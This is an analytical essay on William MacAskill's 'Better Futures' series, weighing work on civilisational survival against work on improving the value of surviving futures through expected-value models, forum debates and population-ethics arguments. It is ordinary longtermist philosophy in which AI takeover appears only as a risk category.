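# MacAskill's "Better Futures": surviving versus flourishing as aims for the long-term future

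## How the argument weighs survival against the value of the future

William MacAskill's *Better Futures*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2025, is a series of essays about how people alive today could make the long-term future go better. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, and the economist Philip Trammell co-wrote a supplement that sets out the argument formally. The series addresses whether people who care about the long run should put their effort into making sure that civilisation survives this century or into making the future better if it does.

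Longtermism is the view that the best actions are mostly those with the best effects on the very long-term future. Many longtermists have concluded that preventing extinction and similar disasters comes first. The best-known version of this priority is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill thinks the rule leaves out a large part of the problem, because a civilisation could survive, and even be wonderful by present standards, while achieving a small fraction of what it might have achieved. He argues that work on this shortfall is comparable in priority to work on survival, and may matter more.

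### The value scale and the two-factor model

MacAskill and Trammell define the value of a future as how much better or worse the universe turns out because of intelligent life that began on Earth. The total extinction of Earth-originating life has value 0. A best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. Values above 1 are possible because a future could be even luckier.

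MacAskill uses gambles to define the values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a best feasible future), as he explained in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A future has value 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 on this scale is worth as much as an increase from 0 to 0.1.

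The supplement derives the model by splitting expected value several times. It first separates the value of everything up to 2100 from the value of everything after, and longtermism allows the authors to set the earlier part aside. They then split the later part by whether civilisation survives this century:

EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future | no survival)

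The last term disappears, because "no survival" means that something has fixed the future at zero value. A further split concerns later centuries. If civilisation outlasts this century but dies out soon afterwards, it realises almost none of the value that a future of a billion years could hold, so that branch contributes roughly nothing either. What remains is the probability of surviving this century, times the probability of surviving afterwards, times the value of a future that survives both periods. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the middle factor. It then multiplies every option by the same constant and cannot alter their ranking, so they drop it:

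EV ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that no event this century locks in a future of near-zero value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future given survival.

Several readers objected that surviving one century is not enough, and that the goal should be lasting security from extinction. In the comments on his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F in the same proportion. That is correct as long as people cannot change the later risk. If they can, lowering it is a third kind of work to consider. MacAskill expects such work to look mostly like work on F, for example making human decision-making wiser. One reader offered space settlement as a counterexample, since several settlements with independent fates lower the risk of extinction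 without anyone becoming wiser.

The word "near" in the definition of S matters. If only a value of exactly 0 counted as failure, a takeover by misaligned AI would usually count as survival, because the AI's civilisation would very probably have some slight value, positive or negative. MacAskill and Trammell therefore treat a future as lost if its value lies between −0.001 and 0.001. Under this definition, standard takeover scenarios lower S. A takeover by an AI that then builds something of moderate worth lowers F instead, and so do some human coups. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, known as s-risks, also belong to F, where large negative values pull down the average. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the boundary can be unintuitive, but they considered dividing futures by whether humans control them and found that line even blurrier. They also assume that F is positive, since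 otherwise raising S would do harm.

When both factors are counted, it is easy to construct a case in which following Maxipok leads to the worse choice. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If the future without the world government has value 1 given survival, the gain from safety is 0.01 and the loss from a worse society is 0.05. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of that paper, pointed out that Bostrom himself presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb. One invented case is weak evidence against a rule of thumb. Whether the rule fails often enough to matter depends on the sizes of S and F.

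### How the ratio moves

MacAskill's main illustration sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 1 and leaving the threats as they are would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

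There are two ways to generalise the comparison. One takes equal shares of each problem, say 1% of the gap between S and 1 against 1% of the gap between F and 1. The ratio of the gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

and it stays the same whether the share is 1% or 100%. The other takes equal percentage points, where the ratio is simply S/F. In the illustration a point of F is worth 0.008 and a point of S is worth 0.001, so the ratio is 8. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares.

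| S | F | Equal shares of each problem | Equal percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

(In the supplement's own table of 1% reductions, the row for S = 0.99 shows the gains from solving each problem completely. The ratio in that row is right.)

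Both ratios equal 1 when S equals F, so the argument needs F to be lower than S, but S need not be high. The bottom row describes someone who expects an AI takeover but trusts any civilisation that avoids one to flourish. For that person, non-survival is 19 times as large a problem as non-flourishing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that F is low because a near-best future is a narrow target and society is unlikely to home in on it.

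MacAskill and Trammell consider any equal-shares ratio from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable, and settle on about 100. MacAskill adds that the expected ratio may exceed a person's median estimate if they take the extreme values seriously. But averaging ratios is a poor guide to action. Suppose someone finds the top row of the table and the row with S = 0.65 equally likely. The two ratios average about 4,900. Yet solving non-flourishing would gain 0.98 in the first case and 0.325 in the second, for an average of about 0.65, while solving non-survival would gain 0.0001 or 0.175, for an average of about 0.088. Given this uncertainty about S and F, the expected gain from solving non-flourishing is about 7.5 times as large as the gain from solving non-survival, far less than the headline ratios suggest.

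### How likely survival is

The series does not argue for any value of S. In the launch post, MacAskill cites extinction risk estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential risk of all kinds this century. Ord's figure dates from 2020, and the superforecasters gave theirs in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' summary, gives a median of 6% among domain experts. The series also cites a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which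 criticised the way the survey framed its questions.

Newer estimates from the 2025 symposium are much further apart. Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforce such a moratorium. Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction well below 1%. Part of this gap comes from definitions, because Moorhouse counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life and Colbourn doubted that such systems would matter morally. MacAskill's own estimates also vary with the definition. In the symposium he put the chance of passing a point of no return towards the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life at 1–5%. In August 2025 he put the risk used in the model, which includes takeover by a valueless AI, at a little under 20%.

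Definitions caused similar trouble in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), which included the symposium. The organisers asked whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. One participant in the *Discussion thread* answered that work on AI risk is almost all about the value of futures where "we" survive, even if every human dies. In MacAskill's model, however, most of that work raises S, so two people could favour the same research and vote on opposite sides.

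A commenter who works full time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, challenged the series under the LessWrong copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* The commenter argued that estimates below 10% for the chance of disaster do not stand up to close examination, that forecasters have spent little time on alignment, and that people grow more pessimistic the longer they study it. An EA Forum reader replied that people who already fear AI are the most likely to enter the field, while those who reject the fears have little reason to publish, so the pattern among specialists is weaker evidence than it seems.

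MacAskill did not need to settle that dispute. His illustration already assumes a 20% risk, and with F at 10% or less, flourishing remains the larger problem until the risk reaches 90%. With F at 10% and even odds of survival, it is still nine times as large. Colbourn's estimate is 90%, the point at which the two problems are equally large. MacAskill accepted that the argument weakens a lot as the risk rises, and the commenter largely agreed with him after he clarified this.

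Their remaining disagreement is about F. The commenter expects that solving alignment would probably lead to near-optimal flourishing, because most humans would want it if they had long enough to think about it. If F is 0.9, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make the two problems equal in size. A person's estimate of F can therefore determine which problem is larger at levels of risk that almost everyone in this debate would accept.

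### Two reasons to discount survival work

In a 2018 post, "Which World Gets Saved", Trammell gave a reason to think that the plain product S × F overstates the value of raising S. If an action prevents a catastrophe, it took place in a world where a catastrophe was coming, and such a world is probably badly run in other ways.

The supplement gives an example with two equally likely states. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Averaged over both, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, which matches the main illustration. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is the badly run one is (0.38 × 0.5) / 0.2, or 95%. Expected F in the rescued world is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the average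 F of 10% would suggest. Abolishing all risk in this two-state world adds only 0.0038 to expected value, compared with the 0.02 obtained by multiplying the average risk by the average F.

The discount depends entirely on the assumed link between danger and bad prospects, and would disappear if F were the same in both states. MacAskill and Trammell mention one consideration against that link. If a given amount of computation can yield far more capability than people now think, AI takeover is more likely, but the most value anyone could create is also greater. A commenter on the launch post proposed a stronger consideration. Competition between companies and countries drives AI risk, but it has also been among the main sources of human progress, so the worlds that come close to disaster might be good ones to save. MacAskill doubted that the historical record carries over. He argued that liberal,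 competitive societies did well partly because they were good at science and growth, which every society may have in a world with very advanced AI. He also said that he felt torn about centralised and decentralised power, and called the original argument a bit of a throwaway. The direction of that argument is plausible, but the factor of five is an illustration, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for its size.

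The other discount comes from the possibility that another civilisation would replace humanity. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop technology and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth stays habitable. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Treating both chances as roughly even leaves about a one in four chance that the region stays empty. If these replacements would on average be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nothing replaced humanity.

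Both guesses are open to challenge. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that evolution probably doesn't tend to produce cumulative technological culture repeatedly, in which case human extinction through an engineered pandemic might well end technological civilisation on Earth permanently. The possibility of aliens settling the region would then be the only reason to discount the value of preventing such an extinction, and would reduce it by about half. MacAskill himself notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life to end could also make the planet less habitable. The discount barely applies to AI takeover, which on his figures makes up most of the risk to survival, because an AI civilisation would plausibly occupy the region and keep aliens out.

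Aliens also reduce F. Suppose they would use a fraction A of our resources if we were absent, that the two sides would split those resources on meeting, and that both would use them equally well. Some of what humanity achieves then replaces what aliens would have done. If f is the expected value of the future before this correction, on a scale where the best feasible future has value 1, then F becomes (f − fA/2) / (1 − fA/2). With f = 0.1 and A = 0.5, F falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

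### Neglect, and what one more unit of effort achieves

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, and the ratios so far concern only scale. MacAskill and Trammell judge flourishing to be 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, counting both money and skilled labour. They expect spending on survival to grow as the dangers become plainer, because almost everyone wants to stay alive. To show how strong this latent demand is, they cite the value of a statistical life, a figure of about $10 million that the US government uses to estimate what its citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, removing a 0.1% chance of death is worth $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion across a population of about 340 million. The supplement gives the total as over $1 trillion. There is no similar latent demand for, for instance, using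 resources outside the solar system well.

Participants in the symposium doubted the calculation. Christopher Clay observed that governments spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease, which suggests that the official figure does not reflect what the public wants. Toby Tremlett, who organised the event, called the figure a yardstick that departments use for small trade-offs and doubted that it is informative about extinction. MacAskill does not expect anyone to spend such sums. His claim requires only that people care more about dying soon than about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now, which is hard to deny. But the reasons a problem is neglected can also make it hard to solve. Tyler John, another participant, described attempts to change the long-run trajectory as roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Many powerful people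 already compete for control, even if few of them are thinking about the distant future.

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, and because of it he does not claim with confidence that flourishing comes first. The size of a problem is a poor guide to what one more unit of effort achieves. A donor achieves nothing by choosing a problem 36 times as large if no available project makes a difference to it.

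The ratio does give a break-even point. Suppose a unit of effort could close either a share r of the gap between S and 1 or a share q of the gap between F and 1. The gains are r(1 − S)F and q(1 − F)S, so flourishing work does more good if q/r is greater than F(1 − S) / [S(1 − F)]. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, that threshold is 1/36. If a sum of money could remove 1% of the risk to survival, raising S from 80% to 80.2%, it would do equal good by raising F from 10% to 10.025%. With S = 0.05 and F = 0.5, the threshold is 19, so flourishing work would have to close more than 19 times as large a share of its gap as survival work to do more good.

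MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, so neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel. Taken literally, this makes q and r about equal and gives flourishing work a 36-fold advantage, or a 100-fold advantage on their preferred estimate of scale. Their stated conclusion is rightly much more modest than these numbers, because the tractability figure is the least certain of the three. If flourishing is only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, the unfavourable end of both ranges, work on it still comes out ahead by a factor of 3.6 in the main illustration, but falls behind under the same assumptions if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5.

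They defend the guess in general terms by arguing that tractability varies less than people suppose. If each doubling of resources typically solves about 10% of a problem, a problem ten times harder needs roughly a thousandfold increase in resources for the same progress, and they think few problems are much harder than that. They also point to work on AI takeover, which looked hopeless to both of them early on and now supports dozens of organisations. This is a single case chosen after it succeeded, but it does show that first impressions of a new field can be badly wrong.

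Critics have pointed to this gap. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* complained that the paper shows that better actions than reducing existential risk may exist, but not that people who look for them would do more good in expectation. Another remarked that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. MacAskill and Trammell partly agree, noting that a single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, while rights for AI systems and rules for space need regulation, often international. They also concede that a new field takes years to produce results, so the case for entering one is stronger if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

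## Why a very good future may still fall far short of the best

The argument for flourishing depends on F being low. In "No Easy Eutopia", the second essay of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future close to the best feasible one is unlikely by default. They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They then ask how common mostly-great futures would be if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

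Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this world could lack most of the value that civilisation might have achieved, even though many people would call it close to ideal.

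### Flaws that the inhabitants might not notice

The most obvious way a very good future could fall short is by being too small. Common-sense utopia occupies one solar system, and a galaxy full of equally happy people could be worth billions of times more. People in the smaller world would have no reason to complain, because a larger population would not make them better off. A civilisation that did expand could still choose the wrong kind of population. On the total view in population ethics, value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the best use of fixed resources might be to support a vast number of modestly happy beings, in which case a small population of very happy ones would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so the same vast population could make the world worse if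 its members fell below that threshold.

Digital minds may eventually far outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they now own software, most of the beings who ever live might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. If digital minds instead receive full political rights, they could multiply until they hold nearly all the votes. On views that give special importance to human values, that could also lose almost all of the value the future could have had.

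People could also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think only the quality of experience matters. Others think a good life also needs things like knowledge and friendship, or that it consists in getting what one wants. These theories mostly support the same policies today, since health, money and education improve lives on all of them. But they would support different choices for a civilisation that could design minds. It might fill the world with blissful machines that never learn anything or care about anyone, which could be ideal if hedonism is true and nearly worthless if it is false.

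Another possible mistake is to allocate the resources of space badly. The first wave of settlement may claim almost everything that civilisation will ever reach. Allocating those resources first come, first served could leave them with a handful of people, while equal shares could give most of them to people who would waste them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, which other people would regard as a colossal waste.

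Moorhouse and MacAskill note that severe moral mistakes have been normal in history, and that the victims often failed to see them as wrongs. Many present-day outlooks also find the modern world deeply flawed, for incompatible reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides, while advocates for animals point to tens of billions of farm animals living in misery. These examples are good evidence that no arrangement of society is safe from serious moral error on every moral view. They are much weaker evidence of how much value any one mistake would lose, since that depends on which view is correct.

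### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model to show how separate mistakes might combine. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. The essay takes the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the best feasible future, although its own definition of that future is the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64. By that definition, the average future has about 5% of the value of the best, and about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

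"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view fussy if mostly-great futures are very rare on that view, with a suggested threshold of about 1%, and easygoing if they are common. The five-factor model is fussy, but small changes to it give very different results. In the table, the best feasible future for each version is that version's 99.99th percentile.

| Version of the model | Average future, as a share of the best | Futures that are mostly great |
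|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| The same, with each factor from 0.5 to 1 | 29% | 8% |
| Product of five factors that always have the same value | 17% | 13% |
| Average of five independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 55% | 62% |

The bottom row shows how much of the result comes from multiplying. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with everyday cases, such as severe depression, which can ruin a life that goes well in every other way. Total utilitarianism is also multiplicative, because a huge population is worth little if its members have lives barely worth living. Neither case shows that a poor allocation of space resources, for example, would spoil everything else.

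The assumption that the factors are independent is harder to defend, because a society that reasons well enough to treat digital minds properly is more likely to get wellbeing right too. Moorhouse (username finm) made a related point in the comments on the essay's forum summary, MacAskill and finm's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). He noted that, in this model, making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor's average.

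The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same discussion. If the future is fragile because many factors must all go right, then most of them will still go wrong whatever anyone does. An action might multiply the value of such a future by ten and still raise it only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. Protecting a world that is already on course for the optimum, for example by preventing a mad dictatorship, would do far more good. MacAskill replied that this holds if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. He also suggested working on cases where society has got all but one factor right, or on improving all the factors together.

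The model is useful only with a modest number of factors. With 100, the average product is about 10⁻³⁰, which seems to imply that work on flourishing outranks work on survival even if it almost never succeeds. That is a far stronger conclusion than MacAskill's, and it doesn't follow, because the "best feasible" future, set at the 99.99th percentile, is itself worth only about 10⁻²⁹. The average future has roughly 10% of that value. With 200 factors, the average future is worth hundreds of thousands of times more than the "best feasible" one, because nearly all the expected value comes from the luckiest 0.01% of futures. A forum reader had asked whether anything important happens in that last 0.01%, and in this model it does.

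The toy model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below zero. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive. The omission matters because the average is so low. If the average good future has 5% of the value of the best, a chance of about 5% of a future as bad as the best is good would cancel all of that value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they do not consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. At a weight of 5, a 1% chance of a civilisation that produced suffering on the scale of the best future's happiness would cancel the average.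 He expects civilisation to create bads less often than it misses opportunities for good, but the toy model can't support that expectation.

### Which moral views are fussy

In addition to the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill support their case by sorting moral views according to how the maximum value civilisation could achieve grows with its resources.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources allow twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources must also be used well. Because each region adds to the total independently on this view, some single arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. If almost every other use yields far less, a mostly-great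 future must devote most of the reachable universe to almost exactly that arrangement.

The evidence that other uses yield far less is indirect. Some health programmes do far more good per dollar than others, and in one survey over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But memories of human experiences are weak evidence about minds that nobody has designed yet. A better reason is that the range of possible uses is enormous and most of them are worth nothing. However, a civilisation would not choose among them at random, so how close it came to the best would depend on what people wanted, a question Moorhouse and MacAskill leave to their next essay.

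A great future might be easier to reach on bounded views, where value can't rise above a ceiling and a modest civilisation could get most of the way there, but not if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a small fraction of the total. Over such a short stretch, a curve that flattens out is almost straight, so in practice the view ranks humanity's options as a linear view would. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* gives this step some support, arguing that under certain circumstances a wide range of views on which value is not a simple sum agree in practice with views on which it is.

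An easygoing view therefore needs a low upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes. Its implications also depend on how it combines good things with bad ones. Suppose x common-sense utopias are worth f(x) = x / (1 + |x|), which rises towards 1 as goods increase and falls towards −1 as bads increase. One common-sense utopia has a value of 0.5 and just counts as mostly great. Now suppose civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach, and one star system's worth of its resources goes to bad things, such as lives full of suffering.

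- If the view scores goods and bads separately and then adds the scores, the future is worth f(10²²) − f(1), or just under 0.5.
- If it subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the future is worth f(10²² − 1), or almost exactly 1.

So when goods and bads are scored separately, one part in 10²² being bad is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. The same share of global wealth, at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more than goods, or if there is no limit to how bad things can get, an even smaller share would be enough.

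This extreme result comes from setting the ceiling so low that a single solar system gets halfway to it. Suppose instead that getting halfway takes 10²¹ stars, a tenth of those within reach. Civilisation could then achieve a mostly-great future by putting about 8% of the stars to the best use, or by using all of them with no more than about 8% going to bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that there is little reason to accept a higher ceiling, because it no longer fits the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to ideal. They also object that the view becomes more like a linear one as the ceiling rises. The first objection is fair, but intermediate views exist and are far less demanding than either extreme.

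Subtracting bads from goods first does produce an easygoing view, but it also produces what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancelled the good things elsewhere, the future would be as bad as extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. The view can also violate stochastic dominance, because its ceiling applies to humanity's contribution and not to the universe. One option can rank below another even if it is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value, and more likely for some levels. Finally, if badness has no limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and the view tends to favour human extinction. But if badness is limited, a billion tortured lives could count for the same as a trillion, as Cosmos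 Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* points out.

A reader of the forum summary suggested valuing a future by multiplying its average wellbeing by a function of population size that flattens out. One more happy solar system barely changes either number, so scale-tipping disappears. MacAskill agreed and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this view, but said that it still needs a ceiling on humanity's own contribution and would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

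The case against easygoing views is largely that they imply strange things in extreme situations. MacAskill acknowledges that linear views do too, and in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) he describes implications of total utilitarianism that he finds very unintuitive. For example, a gamble with a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome, and galaxies of extreme suffering otherwise, can be better than a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss. The total view also recommends filling the universe with copies of whichever mind produces wellbeing most efficiently. He proposes instead that near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value, so that a universe of identical minds would fall far short of a varied one. If he is right, a civilisation that strictly followed the total view would make the kind of subtle, disastrous mistake that "No Easy Eutopia" warns about.

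### Comparing views under uncertainty

Someone unsure which of these views is correct needs a way to weigh them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views: one unbounded, one bounded above and below, and one bounded only above. In their illustration, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. If extinction is set to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, the average is about 0.53, and common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

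They reject this method because it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth, even for choices whose effects had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer either to equalise the spread of values across views, or to compare views in pairs by finding outcomes on which both views agree. Both methods give the unbounded view more influence over choices about how good the future could be, so the combined judgment is fussy too.

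The choice of method can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction, while an ambitious option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction, because the view with no lower limit gives the worst feasible future a value of −10,000. Equalising the spread puts the cautious option slightly ahead, and comparing in pairs puts the ambitious option far ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion, but they mention a reply on behalf of bounded views. A believer in unbounded value who did not yet know what the world was like would most want influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, and might accept having little influence here.

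This also makes F harder to estimate, because the S × F model uses the same scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Someone evenly split between a view on which F is 0.8 and one on which it is 0.01 can't just average them to get about 0.4, since much more may be at stake on one view than on the other. MacAskill made this point to Shulman, who had argued that success is worth more in worlds where it comes easily. MacAskill accepted that argument for worlds where people come to agree on the best values, but not for worlds where success is easy only because an easygoing moral view is true.

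### Gambles and fractions

If value is defined through gambles, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction has a value of at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. That makes it better than any guaranteed future that is not mostly great, however wonderful that future would be to live in. In their forum summary, MacAskill and finm give a more extreme example, a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of a best-case future with a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but conclude that the intuition is mistaken. They add in the essay that such a ranking concerns which prospect to hope for. Someone could accept it and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

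That distinction makes the conclusion less alarming, but it does not answer the objection. On this scale, judging that the guarantee is better is the same as judging that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. The intuition is therefore direct evidence about the disputed value, and rejecting it requires more confidence in the arguments against easygoing views than in the intuition.

Moorhouse raised a related worry about his own framework in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Describing a future as having 0.00001 of the value of the best can make it sound barren, but the score only measures how it compares with what else was possible. Its joy and freedom would still be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far.

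The scale also causes a problem for the distinction between surviving and flourishing. On a linear view, a civilisation that settled permanently into common-sense utopia this century would have a value of roughly 10⁻²². The supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), sets the cutoff for survival at 0.001, so this civilisation would count as not having survived. Even a permanent civilisation spanning the Milky Way would fall below the cutoff.

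No longer counting such futures as survival leaves the expected value of the future unchanged, but it changes the comparison between the two problems. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover. In half of those cases it settles into a pleasant but tiny future this century, and in the other half it achieves 0.2 on average. If the tiny futures count as survival, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which gives the ratio of 36 from MacAskill's main illustration. Under the supplement's definition they don't count as survival, so S is 0.4, F is 0.2, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

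## Whether agreement or trade would lead people to a great future

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will likewise aim at a mostly-great future. Most people with power might come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Failing that, a minority might do so and bargain with everyone else.

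Whether people reached a great future through agreement or trade, some of them would have to want the good *de dicto*, meaning that they want whatever turns out to be good. Suppose Alice spends her time fighting racism. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she wants the good only *de re*, meaning that she cares about a particular thing that happens to be good. If she would switch to the better thing, she wants the good *de dicto*. Some philosophers find this motive implausibly "fetishistic". Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a great future is a narrow target, and that hitting it would be a coincidence unless some people were trying to.

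### Whether most people will converge

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that a surprising number of people expect wide moral convergence. Some of them doubt that objective moral truths exist, yet think even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of a near-best future.

One reason for hope is that people already agree on a lot. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people can agree on them without sharing goals. That agreement may not last, since the rival theories of wellbeing that now support the same policies would support different ones once people could design minds. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up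 polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moral progress offers another reason for hope. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved, and most undemocratic governments now at least pretend to be democratic. But people raised on modern values tend to see history as progress towards them. The trend may also be an accident of which countries industrialised first or won the major wars. Or it may depend on liberal societies doing better economically, which could change once human labour has no economic value. Much past reform also happened because victims protested. Chickens and people who will never exist can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. This last objection is the strongest because it holds even if all the past progress was real.

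In the comments on MacAskill's summary, a forum reader, OscarD, suggested that a minority who seek moral truth could slowly persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD answered that the truth-seekers would still move others somewhat in the right direction even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. That is fair, but gradual persuasion needs time to work before anyone makes lasting decisions.

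Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people agree partly because they have reflected so little. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whatever directions they chose, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model each person's moral view as a point that drifts at random from a shared start. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, and is always √2 times the expected distance of either view from the start. But this model assumes that nothing pulls the points together. If good arguments pulled every view towards the same place, and pulled harder on more distant views, the views would stop spreading apart, but whether such a pull exists depends on what ethics is.

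### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true, because people would have something to converge on. But the correct view might strike most people as alien, and they might not act on it. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn moral truths that would require large sacrifices, much as many people dislike hearing lectures on how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it, so people might learn the truth and ignore it. Convergence could therefore fail even if realism is true, but these arguments don't show that it probably would, since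 nobody knows how alien the truth would be.

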